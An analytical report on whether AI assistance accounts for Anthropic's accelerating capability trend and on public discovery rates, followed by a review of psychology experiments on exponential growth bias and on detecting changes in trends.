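However, Anthropic had already adopted reasoning training by February 2025, when it released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The change delayed until late 2025 would therefore have to be narrower, such as a large increase in reinforcement learning on long coding tasks. Anthropic's old pace of about 15.5 points a year was also already close to the 17 at which OpenAI later settled. If the same training change were the whole explanation, we would expect Anthropic's old pace to have been slower.

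Popst's dates also support METR's case. Eighteen months after April 2024 is October 2025, so AI tools became useful to researchers at about the time Anthropic's trend turned upward. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should fall back toward OpenAI's once the new methods are fully in use, but it should hold or keep rising if AI assistance is now the main cause.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

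METR reached its 80% figure partly by considering other explanations. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that any of these could have sustained it for a year. It also relied on interviews in which researchers described large gains from AI, and on early signs that Claude was doing research unaided in several parts of the training process. One researcher said the team had found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas at a time and see which worked.

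The timing counts against AI assistance as the original cause. A model takes months to train, so the first models above the old trend came mostly from work done before AI tools were much help. Anthropic interviewed the people behind Mythos Preview's advances and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. METR's concession about late 2025 is consistent with this. But AI assistance must then have taken over as the other causes faded, and its growing contribution must have closely matched their decline to produce METR's single straight line after October 2025. A gradual increase like the one dprkay describes would need less of a coincidence.

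Staff estimates are of little help in measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development. In informal Slack polls in October, employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them quickly and because an individual's productivity gain can't be taken as the company's. METR (2026) had raised similar objections in May to an earlier Anthropic survey, criticizing its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

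Even an accurate productivity figure would need converting into a pace of progress. A simple model is

pace of progress = (productivity)^a

where a is below 1 because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Todd thinks a 1.6-fold gain in productivity would make progress about 1.2 times as fast, which implies an a of 0.39. Anthropic was more pessimistic in April, when it estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff had reported. That implies an a of 0.19.

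| Gain in productivity | Pace with a = 0.39 | Pace with a = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 times | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 times | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 40 times | 4.2 | 2.0 |

The AI Futures Project interprets METR's estimates to mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With Todd's numbers, researchers would have to be about 4 times as productive to reach that speed, which is believable given that staff reported being 12 times as productive. With Anthropic's numbers, they would have to be 18 times as productive, which is more than the staff reported. METR's attribution is therefore plausible only if compute limits research less than Anthropic thought in April, or if AI also helps in ways this formula leaves out, such as by choosing better experiments.

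Hiring is the most visible alternative explanation. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes named it as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another favored a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, and the old trend already includes steady staff growth. Only faster hiring, or better use of the new people, would help explain a bend.

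All of this concerns tasks whose answers are easy to check. Naam argues that progress on real work is slower, but he relies almost entirely on evidence from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not published comparable data. It is unknown whether Anthropic's acceleration extends to messier work.

### Discovery rates outside the companies

If AI speeds up research, public records of discoveries should eventually show it. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* gathered such records from several fields and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. The paper did not formally test for a break. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain despite its checks.

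Reports of software vulnerabilities accelerated most sharply. The last column below converts METR's counts for part of 2026 to a full-year rate and compares it with 2025.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Credited to AI in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 15 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 18 | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 37 | 2.8 times |
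| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 26 | 2.5 times |

Many of the newly found vulnerabilities are minor, and in cURL, those found by AI were more often minor than those found without it. But the number of cURL vulnerabilities rated above "low" also rose, from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. The security company VulnCheck found that known vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while those known to have been exploited rose by only 10%. That gap may narrow, because exploitation can come months or years after disclosure.

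The number of bugs found depends on both the ability of the tools and the effort put into searching. If a new tool halves the cost of finding a bug and companies spend four times as much on the search, they find eight times as many bugs, but the tool accounts for only a factor of two. Spending did rise, and Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The supply of old bugs is also limited, so during an intense search, discoveries could peak and then decline even if the tools keep improving.

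METR found a likely acceleration in mathematics, but it is harder to measure. The number of combinatorics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but AI makes papers easier to write as well as theorems easier to prove. Lists of open problems drawn up before AI could solve them are a better test. From 2019 to 2025, mathematicians solved 13 of the 100 problems on one such list, by the mathematician Ben Green, or just under two a year. Three more were fully or partly solved between December 2025 and August 2026, two of them by AI. At the old rate, three or more solutions in seven and a half months would happen by chance about 11% of the time, which fits METR's description of the evidence from such lists as weak.

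METR found no clear acceleration in optimization, where researchers try to make an algorithm faster or more efficient. Its seven series included the NanoGPT speedrun, the chess engine Stockfish and the commercial solver Gurobi. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and its developers credit a language model with only one change, a 0.6% speedup. Some of the series change so rarely that they could hardly have shown a break by August. Gurobi publishes one major release a year, and nobody has beaten the record for the Hutter Prize, a text-compression contest, since October 2023.

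Optimization is the closest of METR's three fields to AI research, so the lack of a break there is the most relevant to Anthropic. If AI accounts for most of a doubling in one company's progress, one might expect volunteers with similar tools to be speeding up too. METR suggests that companies may be keeping their algorithmic discoveries secret. Companies also limit what outsiders can do, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI development. Volunteers also have far less compute for running AI agents. These explanations are reasonable, but they also make the public record a poor test of progress inside the companies.

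### Matrix multiplication, 3SUM and the Riemann hypothesis

One of METR's seven optimization series, which tracked the exponent of matrix multiplication, was soon out of date. The exponent describes how quickly the work grows as matrices get larger. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered it by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.371, and METR saw no sign of acceleration. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof that the true value is exactly 2.25. That drop was about 50 times the total of the six earlier improvements. The proof also shows that no algorithm can achieve a lower exponent, so the series now contains a level shift but has no later progress from which to measure a new slope.

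Another result shows how poorly a numerical record can measure importance. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two assumptions on which computer scientists had based many other results. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the exponent in the running time fell from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, so the advance would barely show on a chart of running times.

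The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was on three of the lists that METR examined: Hilbert's, Smale's and the Millennium Prize Problems. Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have now proved it. The proof counts as a solution on all three lists, but it is one discovery, and those lists are too short to give a reliable rate. The problem's difficulty is better evidence than the count, because mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis since 1859, which makes a modest increase in search effort an unlikely explanation.

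These results make METR's finding of "some" acceleration in mathematics look too cautious. They also suggest that benchmarks can miss gains, since METR noted that improvement in AI's scores on mathematics tests had not sped up much even as famous problems were solved. They are weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, because a proof can be checked without running an experiment, and a better exponent for multiplying very large matrices does not necessarily speed up multiplication of the matrices used in training.

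## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Most people who follow AI judge where it is heading from a few scores or a chart, without ever fitting a curve. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment since the 1970s and found that people usually underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become, a tendency known as exponential growth bias.

Suppose the best model's time horizon is 10 hours and doubles every four months. In two years it doubles six times, growing 64-fold to 640 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Someone who assumes it will keep growing by 5 hours every four months, as it did in the last four, expects it to grow fourfold to 40 hours, or one working week.

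### Extending a series of numbers

The psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic experiment in 1975. Teichman and Zamir (2022) recount in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* that participants saw a pollution index for the years 1970 to 1974, either as a graph or as the numbers 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some had to predict the index for 1979 by intuition. Each value in the series is about 2.7 times the one before, so the same growth would take the index to about 22,000. Ninety percent of participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

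Wagenaar and Sagaria summed up the answers in a formula. If a series grows by a factor of e^b each year, people extend it as if the yearly factor were

αe^(βb)

β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account, and α reflects their general willingness to name large numbers. Someone with perfect intuition would have an α and a β of 1. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put the typical β at about 0.20 for numbers and 0.04 for graphs. With α at 1, a β of 0.20 leads to a forecast of about 400 for the pollution index in 1979, and a β of 0.04 leads to about 180, hardly more than the last value shown.

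This famous study is not the best evidence for the bias. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it seriously flawed and warns that researchers cite it more and more often without checking it. The story is also hard to believe, because no real pollution index nearly triples every year for a decade. Some participants may have given low answers because they sensibly doubted the story, rather than because they had poor intuition. But other researchers have since found the same underestimation with different tasks.

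The pond-and-duckweed problem is named after an old puzzle in which a patch of duckweed doubles every day and covers a pond on day 30. Many people guess that it covers half the pond around day 15, but the answer is day 29. In a 1979 paper on the problem, Wagenaar and Timmers replaced the numbers with a picture, and participants still underestimated the growth.

Seeing more data points does not improve people's forecasts of exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) showed 128 psychology students three, five or seven numbers from the same curve and asked them to predict its value after a further period equal to the one the numbers covered. The table gives the answers for a series that rises from 3 to 148. The students' forecasts are calculated from the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the responses.

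| Numbers shown | Typical forecast | Forecast from the simplest polynomial | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 780 | 737 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 440 | 2,625 | 8,100 |
| 7 | 320 | 4,035 | 8,100 |

The third column tests a theory by the psychologist G. V. Jones that people continue the simplest polynomial that passes through the numbers. That polynomial gets steeper with more numbers, so forecasts should have risen, but they fell. Wagenaar and Timmers think people estimate growth from the first few differences between neighboring numbers, which are smaller when the numbers are closer together.

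The fitted values of β were all close to zero, between −0.09 and 0.07. Students who saw a faster-growing series started from a higher last number but projected hardly any more growth from there. The value of α, however, changed with the amount of data. Students who saw three widely spaced numbers sensed that the answer would be large, but they were no more sensitive to the growth rate.

People forecast exponential series much more accurately when the numbers fall. In 1977 Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were close to correct. In one of the steepest series, the median forecast was about three times too high, whereas a β of 0.20 gives a forecast about 37 times too low for a series rising at the same rate.

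Timmers and Wagenaar suggest making growth easier to grasp by presenting it as a decline in its inverse, such as how many liters of gasoline a dollar buys instead of the price of a liter. They also asked some students when a falling series would reach a given level, instead of how low it would be in 1980. Those answers were better still, and even the weaker students, at the third quartile, were at most two years late.

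### Loans and savings

Questions about money avoid the doubt over whether growth will continue, because the experimenter can state the rate and the period. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, extended Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula to loans with regular payments. In the simplest case, with α at 1, people perceive a sum that grows at rate i for t periods as growing by a factor of

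(1 + i)^(βt)

instead of (1 + i)^t. Stango and Zinman had no direct measurement of each household's bias, so they used a question from American surveys of 1977 and 1983. It asked people what they would expect to repay in total for a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly installments, and then what interest rate that implied. Nearly everyone's rate was too low. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman accounted for many other differences between them.

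The question is a rough measure of exponential growth bias, though. Suppose someone expects to repay $1,200 on a $1,000 loan and says the interest rate is 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, mainly because the borrower pays off part of the loan every month and on average owes little more than half of the $1,000. Someone who allowed for the shrinking balance but ignored compounding would say 37%, which is close. The error therefore comes more from misunderstanding installment loans than from misjudging exponential growth.

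Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, measured the bias more directly. In their model, people split the interest into a part that compounds and a part that doesn't. For a constant rate i over T periods, the perceived growth factor is

(1 + Ai)^T + (1 − A)iT

A is the person's accuracy. (Levy and Tasoff call it α, but it is a different quantity from Wagenaar and Sagaria's α.) When A is 1, the formula gives true compound growth, and when A is 0, it gives simple interest, which adds the same amount every period.

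Levy and Tasoff put ten such questions to 569 people from a nationally representative American panel and paid them for accuracy. In one question, participants estimated what $100 would become after 20 periods, growing 10% per period. The correct answer is $673, but someone with an A of 0 would say $300, and someone with the median A of 0.53 would say about $375.

A third of the participants had an A of exactly zero and only 4% were completely correct, even though they had a week to answer at home and could use any tool. The 6% who reported using an online calculator had a median A of 0.96, but they may already have been better at such questions.

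A fully accurate person had 55% to 90% more in savings than a fully biased person of the same income, age and education. Levy and Tasoff caution that the bias may not have caused the difference, since people with more savings also get more practice with compound interest.

The bias can also make people overestimate growth. If an asset gains 60% in one period and nothing in the next, a fully biased person averages the two and expects 30% growth per period, but the true compound rate is 26.5%. In one question, the gains and losses canceled out exactly, but 58% of participants thought the asset would grow.

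### What people may be doing instead

Very different habits of thought can produce nearly the same forecast. The table shows the forecasts that several of them produce for the opening example, in which a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every four months for two years.

| Way of forecasting | Forecast after two years |
|---|---|
| Correct compounding | 64 |
| Repeat the last four-month gain | 4 |
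| Add the starting amount every four months (simple interest) | 7 |
| Start from today's value and move a tenth of the way to the correct answer | 7.3 |
| Expect growth to fade by a fifth every four months | 7.7 |
| Let the gains grow, but by a constant amount | 9.3 |

The first two mistakes are linear extrapolation, the third is anchoring on a recent value, the fourth is trend damping, and the last is a partial adjustment for curvature. A single forecast isn't enough to tell the last four apart, so the experiments that separate them use series for which the predictions differ more.

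Timmers and Wagenaar's results for falling series are evidence against the idea that people extrapolate linearly. A straight line through the last two numbers of their example, 1,097 and 403, drops below zero within a year, but students' forecasts for steep series were too high, so they must have expected the decline to slow down. In Levy and Tasoff's study, participants more often made the opposite mistake. When an asset had a negative interest rate, twice as many of them underestimated its final value as overestimated it, which is what subtracting the same amount every period would produce.

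Levy and Tasoff told participants the growth rate, and a third of them apparently multiplied it by the number of periods. Timmers and Wagenaar's students had to work out the rate from a series, and mostly underestimated it. Exponential growth bias may therefore have more than one mechanism.

Anchoring on the last value in a series should make people expect too little change in any trend. The psychologists Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers tested this in *Trend Damping* (2013), which compares explanations for damping, the tendency to forecast a flatter continuation than the trend just seen. Participants' forecasts showed the usual damping for steep and accelerating series. But when the slope was shallow or growth was already slowing, participants expected more change than the trend implied, which anchoring can't explain.

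Harvey and Reimers also tested whether participants' forecasts were pulled toward the average of the trends they had seen in the same session. This had some effect, but participants damped trends even in their first forecasts. The remaining explanation is that people have learned from experience how trends usually behave. Most growth in everyday life eventually fades, so expecting it to fade is often sensible. This expectation becomes a bias when a trend keeps its pace for unusually long or speeds up.

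Experiments with graphs support the idea that people adjust only partly for curvature. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend scatterplots of linear and exponential trends. Participants extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated noisy exponential ones. A model in which people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve explained the errors. People did better with a smooth curve than with noisy points, so part of the problem seems to be recognizing the shape rather than continuing it.

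The accurate linear forecasts are hard to reconcile with the idea that people damp trends in general. Harvey and Reimers found that damping depends on how steep a series is and on what else people have seen, so the results may differ because the experiments used different trends.

### Graphs and scales

Ciccione and colleagues found that people underestimated exponential growth less on a logarithmic axis, which turns it into a straight line. Hutzler and colleagues (2021) found a similar result in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, using 122 participants and 20 graphs of an epidemic. On linear axes, people underestimated most when the epidemic was already far advanced, while their forecasts on logarithmic axes were near the target.

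Other evidence favors the linear scale. Alessandro Romano, Chiara Sotis and colleagues showed Americans a graph of COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and asked which of two weeks had more deaths. About 84% answered correctly with a linear scale and 41% with a logarithmic one. A rise from 1,000 to 2,000 deaths looks bigger on a logarithmic scale than one from 10,000 to 15,000, though the second adds five times as many deaths.

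These results conflict less than they seem to, because participants answered different questions. To extend a trend, people need the growth rate, which a logarithmic scale shows. Romano and colleagues instead asked how much was added, and this is easier to see on a linear scale. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* tested this idea directly and found that either scale can mislead when it doesn't suit the task.

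The way data is displayed also affects forecasts. People forecast COVID-19 cases more accurately from tables than from line graphs of the same data, but those who saw the graphs were more confident. The lower accuracy with graphs agrees with the low β for graphs in Wagenaar and Sagaria's work. ScienceAlert describes an experiment in which more than 4,000 people forecast a fictitious company's sales and gave consistently lower forecasts when the past sales appeared as a bar chart.

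### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate of 26% a day and a doubling time of three days describe the same epidemic, but people respond to them very differently. Schonger and Sele compared the two in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), with 102 to 116 people in each group. The correct answers correspond to 974 initial cases multiplying for 30 days.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times |
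|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases at 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing from the faster rate to the slower | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

For the faster epidemic, 90% of people underestimated the number of cases when they knew the growth rate, compared with 67% when they knew the doubling time. People can count through ten doublings, but working from a growth rate of 26% a day requires thirty multiplications.

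People were worst at judging the benefit of slowing the epidemic. The correct answer is the difference between the first two rows. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele compared each person's answer with the difference between that person's own two forecasts. About two-thirds of those who had growth rates, and three-quarters of those who had doubling times, gave a smaller answer, so they underestimated the effect of a change in the growth rate even relative to their own forecasts.

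### Correcting the bias

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies run in the second half of March 2020, as coronavirus cases in the United States rose steeply. The participants were Americans recruited through Amazon's online platform for small paid tasks.

In the first study, people estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their answers formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, they understated the growth by 46%. Conservatives made larger errors than liberals. The task partly tested what people remembered from the news, so the political difference may reflect which reports they had seen as well as how they think about growth.

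In the second study, half the participants got a short warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upward more than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more strongly. But the control group didn't get the doubling time, so the warning may have worked by informing people rather than by correcting a bias.

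The third study avoids this problem. All participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Half gave a single answer, and half worked up to it in five three-day steps. The second group's final estimates were 2.7 times as high as the first group's. The second group also supported social distancing more, and its higher estimates statistically accounted for the difference.

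Breaking the forecast into steps had not helped in the 1970s. Wagenaar and Timmers report that people who extended a series year by year used the same low growth factor at every step. Those participants had to infer the factor, which probably explains the difference. Lammers and colleagues supplied it and matched the steps to the doubling time, so each step required only a doubling. Lammers and colleagues instead suggest that people were readier to understand because the virus was so prominent and personally important. They cite earlier evidence that experience of hyperinflation in Israel made people more receptive to such help.

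A higher forecast can be less accurate. US cases had stopped doubling every three days by early April 2020, so anyone who extrapolated the March rate for long would have predicted far too many. People learned from the exercise what a constant doubling time implies, but they still had to judge whether it would last.

An interactive chart had no effect on how well participants did in Levy and Tasoff's experiment, even though it made some of the questions almost trivial. The chart showed how $100 would grow at the relevant interest rate. After the first ten questions, 185 participants got it and 384 did not. Levy and Tasoff suspect that the people who would have benefited from it were already using tools of their own.

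People may also not know when they need help. Lammers and colleagues cite findings that people who consistently think linearly are especially confident in their wrong forecasts. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered to sell participants help with the arithmetic. The amount participants would pay was hardly related to how much the help would improve their answers.

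### Education and lasting effects

Levy and Tasoff found no link between accuracy and either schooling or age, so a longer education does not seem to help. Specific mathematical knowledge may help, since it reduced errors in Ciccione and colleagues' graph experiment. But the tasks were quite different, because someone with a spreadsheet and a week to work needs to realize that interest compounds, while someone looking at a scatterplot has to recognize a curve.

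*The exponential growth bias in graphs* suggests that mathematical training mainly helps people benefit from instruction. Participants from the humanities and the formal sciences did about equally well at first, but after a short lesson, those with more mathematical education had improved more.

There is much less evidence on whether lessons last. Participants were tested immediately after the lesson on graphs and the coronavirus instructions, so those results show only an immediate effect. Without help, the bias looks fairly stable. Of the control participants whom Levy and Tasoff classed as fully biased on the first ten questions, 62% were also fully biased on the next ten. Levy and Tasoff also mention a more encouraging result from rural China, where explaining compounding face to face, combined with financial advice, had a large effect on savings. That suggests thorough teaching can change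 behavior, although the advice may explain part of the effect.

### What carries over to AI

These experiments asked people about the growth of pollution, duckweed, money, sales and disease. Applying their results to AI assumes that people see AI progress as a growing number. Someone who judges progress by using a chatbot every few months has no series of numbers to extend, and may misjudge it for other reasons.

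The choice of measure affects how well people who do follow the numbers can forecast progress. Since people extend straight lines well, someone could correctly forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is nearly straight, and still badly underestimate the time horizon in hours. But an index point means little to most people, so they would still have to work out what another 15 points would let a model do.

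The way a growth rate is worded should matter too, if people judge AI growth the way they judge growth in savings. In Levy and Tasoff's model, people neglect more compounding when the rate is stated for a shorter period. The table shows what a fully biased person would expect after two years from three descriptions of the same growth.

| Description | Expected growth in two years | Actual growth |
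|---|---|---|
| 19% a month | 5.5-fold | 64-fold |
| Doubling every four months | 7-fold | 64-fold |
| Eightfold a year | 15-fold | 64-fold |

A harder problem is that nobody knows the right answer for AI. Experimenters can tell people to assume that growth continues, and then any shortfall in their estimates is an error. But a person who expects the time horizon to grow only tenfold in two years may have poor intuition about doubling, or may have thought it through and concluded that progress will slow. An experiment could separate the two by asking what the horizon would be if it kept doubling every four months, and then what the person actually expects. Only a low answer to the first question would show exponential growth bias.

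The participants also differ from the people whose AI forecasts matter most. Professional forecasters usually fit curves by computer, which removes the arithmetic error, but they can still choose the wrong curve. The bias is probably stronger among voters, journalists and officials who look at a chart without calculating anything.

Schonger and Sele's finding about slower epidemics may be the most relevant to decisions about the pace of AI. If the doubling time lengthened from four months to eight, the horizon would grow 8-fold in two years instead of 64-fold. If people judge this as they judged the epidemic, they will underestimate the effect of the slower pace, and probably also the effect of an acceleration.

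## Experiments on noticing that a trend has changed

People who understand what a four-month doubling time implies can still fail to notice when it shortens to two months. This differs from exponential growth bias, in which people misjudge where a steady trend leads. The opposite of missing a change is wrongly concluding that the pace has changed because one model scored well. Psychologists study both missed changes and false alarms by showing people a stream of data that may or may not contain a change and recording whether they report one.

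### The two-urn experiments

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, used two urns to test how people detect a change. One held mostly red balls and the other mostly blue, in mirrored proportions. A computer started by drawing from the red urn. Before each draw, it had a fixed chance of switching to the blue urn, and it never switched back. In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago played 18 games of ten balls each. After every ball, they stated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more for accurate answers.

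Two numbers describe each game. The chance of a switch before any one draw, q, ranged from 2% to 20%. The strength of the signal, d, is how many times likelier a blue ball is to come from the blue urn than from the red one. It ranged from 1.5, with urns split 60 to 40, to 9, with urns split 90 to 10. Both numbers stayed on the screen throughout, so participants had everything they needed to work out the right answer with Bayes' rule. In terms of odds (the probability of a switch divided by the probability of no switch), the rule is

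new odds = d × (old odds + q) / (1 − q)

after a blue ball. After a red ball, the player divides by d instead of multiplying.

Massey and Wu found that people respond mainly to the balls and too little to q and d, a pattern they call system neglect. Because people react in much the same way in every game, they react too little where a blue ball means a lot and too much where it means little, at least by comparison.

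Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) ran a replication with 30 people in a brain scanner, reported in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*. They estimated that participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as if it were 3.7%, and a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%. Participants treated a signal strength of 1.5 as if it were 2.0, and one of 9 as if it were 3.5.

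If the first ball is blue, the correct odds of a change in a stable game with weak signals (q = 1%, d = 1.5) are 1.5 × 0.01/0.99, or 0.015, which is a probability of 1.5%. In an unstable game with clear signals (q = 10%, d = 9), they are 9 × 0.1/0.9, or 1, which is a probability of 50%. The table compares these answers with those implied by Wang and colleagues' estimates, and also covers the case where the second ball is blue too.

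| Game | Correct, one blue ball | People, one blue ball | Correct, two blue balls | People, two blue balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches rare, signals weak | 1.5% | 7% | 4% | 19% |
| Switches common, signals clear | 50% | 20% | 92% | 54% |

In the stable game, people's estimates of the probability that something has changed are about five times too high. In the unstable game, they put that probability near 50% when the switch has almost certainly happened.

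### Ruling out simple error, and changing the task

Careless answers could produce a similar pattern, because when the right answer is 98%, almost all mistakes will be too low. Massey and Wu therefore ran a second experiment, with 32 students, in which the correct final answer was always near 40%, 50% or 60%. In one game, three red balls came before three blue ones, with rare switches and weak signals. In another, the order was red, red, blue, red, blue, red, with more frequent switches and clearer signals. The correct probability of a switch is about 41% in both. Across such matched games, people gave higher answers when the balls suggested a change and lower ones when only q and d did.

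In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the color of the next ball. They should have started to predict blue as soon as a switch was more likely than not. In the game with the rarest switches and weakest signals, they first predicted blue when the true probability of a switch averaged 11%. With the most frequent switches and the clearest signals, they waited until it averaged 90%. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they would have if they had followed Bayes' rule.

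That excess did not appear in the first experiment, where the typical participant reacted too little in 11 of the 12 combinations of q and d. System neglect predicts where people will react more and where they will react less, but not how strongly they will react overall. The task also seems to matter, because someone stating a probability can move it a few points at a time, while someone who must say red or blue can only keep their answer or switch it.

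### Whether experience helps

Massey and Wu's participants faced new values of q and d in every game, which gave them little chance to learn. In *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), each of 240 students had one pair of values for all 20 games and was told after each game when the switch had happened. The same pattern appeared, and students overreacted most when switches were rare and signals were weak. Of 48 comparisons between conditions, 43 were in the direction that system neglect predicts, as were 40 of the 48 in the last four games.

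Players did most of their learning where signals were clearest. Li and colleagues attribute this to the feedback players get. When signals are weak, the response that would have earned the most in one game often does badly in the next, so players can't tell whether a habit is good or just happened to work.

Two extensions of this work are closer to real forecasting. In 2011, Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen found system neglect among people forecasting demand from a series of numbers, where changes could be of any size. In 2023, Seifert, Ulu and Guha found a similar pattern among buyers and sellers setting prices.

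### Finding a change in a chart

Speekenbrink, Twyman and Harvey (2012), in *Change detection under autocorrelation*, asked 50 people to act as trainee flood engineers. Each person saw 60 charts of hourly water levels over 50 hours and knew that half of the charts contained a lasting rise. The rise averaged 8 units, and the random shock in each hour had a standard deviation of about 2.2. The charts differed in autocorrelation, the extent to which high readings follow other high readings.

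| Autocorrelation | Rises detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 76% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 24% |

When shocks persist, a single large one keeps the water level high for hours, which looks like a lasting rise. People were less confident about these charts but reported more changes.

Most participants seem to have pictured the best-fitting step in the data and judged whether it was larger than the scatter around it. A model of this rule fitted 47 of the 50 participants better than a full Bayesian calculation or a search for the largest single jump. The rule ignores autocorrelation. A version that also ignored the scatter fitted just as well. Using that version would be a purer form of system neglect, but the charts differed too little in scatter to show which version participants used.

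Reimers and Harvey (2011), in *Sensitivity to autocorrelation in judgmental time series forecasting*, found that when people forecast a series whose values were independent of one another, they implicitly assumed that a high value would partly persist. This suggests why people may mistake noise for change even in such a series.

Noise can also lead people to see a change where there is none. In *Visual analysis of single-case time series* (Matyas and Greenwood, 1990), 37 postgraduate students judged 27 charts of a patient's behavior before and after treatment. False alarm rates ranged from 16% to 84% and rose with both noise and autocorrelation. Miss rates ranged from 0% to 22% and did not vary significantly with the size of the true effect.

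The 84% error rate is not believable because it comes from a single chart that a standard statistical model also gets wrong. Four of the five possible answers indicated some kind of change, though half the charts had none, and the formula used to generate the charts added a real difference whenever errors were correlated. Bishara, Peller and Galuska (2021) removed these flaws in *Misjudgment of interrupted time-series graphs due to serial dependence* and found that autocorrelation still misled the 50 members of the public and 46 graduate students they tested.

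### People against statistical detectors

Speekenbrink and colleagues ran a Bayesian detector on the same water-level charts, plus those from a second experiment with 70 students. It found 92% of the rises and raised false alarms on 16% of the charts without one, while people averaged about 73% and 10% respectively. The detector reported changes more readily than people did, but it was also better at distinguishing charts with a rise from those without. Its rates give a d′, a standard measure of this ability that is separate from the tendency to report a change, of about 2.4, compared with 1.5 to 2.2 for people. The detector had an advantage because its model matched the process that had generated the charts.

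In half of its false alarms, the detector placed the start of the rise after hour 33, though a rise could begin anywhere from hour 11 to hour 40. Few readings follow a late change, so a short run of high readings is enough to suggest one.

Changes are harder for everyone to detect in shorter series. In *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs*, Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021) gave five behavior analysts with doctorates 1,024 simulated charts, each with three or five points before a treatment and five or ten after it.

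| Judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Five experts | 63% to 74% |
| Counting rule | 73% |
| Two trained classifiers | 77% and 81% |

Since 62.5% of the charts contained a real effect, anyone who answered yes every time would have done about as well as the two weakest experts. Those two were cautious, raising few false alarms but missing many effects, while the expert who caught the most effects also raised the most false alarms. On average, any two experts agreed on only 75% of the charts. The classifiers had been trained on 96,000 charts from the same generator, and no such training set exists for AI progress.

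The counting rule needs no training. The analyst extends the average and the trend line of the early points, raises both by a quarter of a standard deviation, and counts how many later points lie above both. Five out of five, or eight out of ten, counts as a change. The rule matched or beat all but two of the experts, who led by one percentage point. According to *Slope Identification and Decision Making*, the US Department of Education's clearinghouse for research evidence has since limited the role of judging such charts by eye.

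People are good at spotting a change when it is obvious. In *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020), five annotators marked changes in test series for which the correct answers were known. In two of the four series with a change, all five placed it within three time steps of the correct point, and none marked a change in the series that had none. They had the most trouble with a series that had a seasonal cycle.

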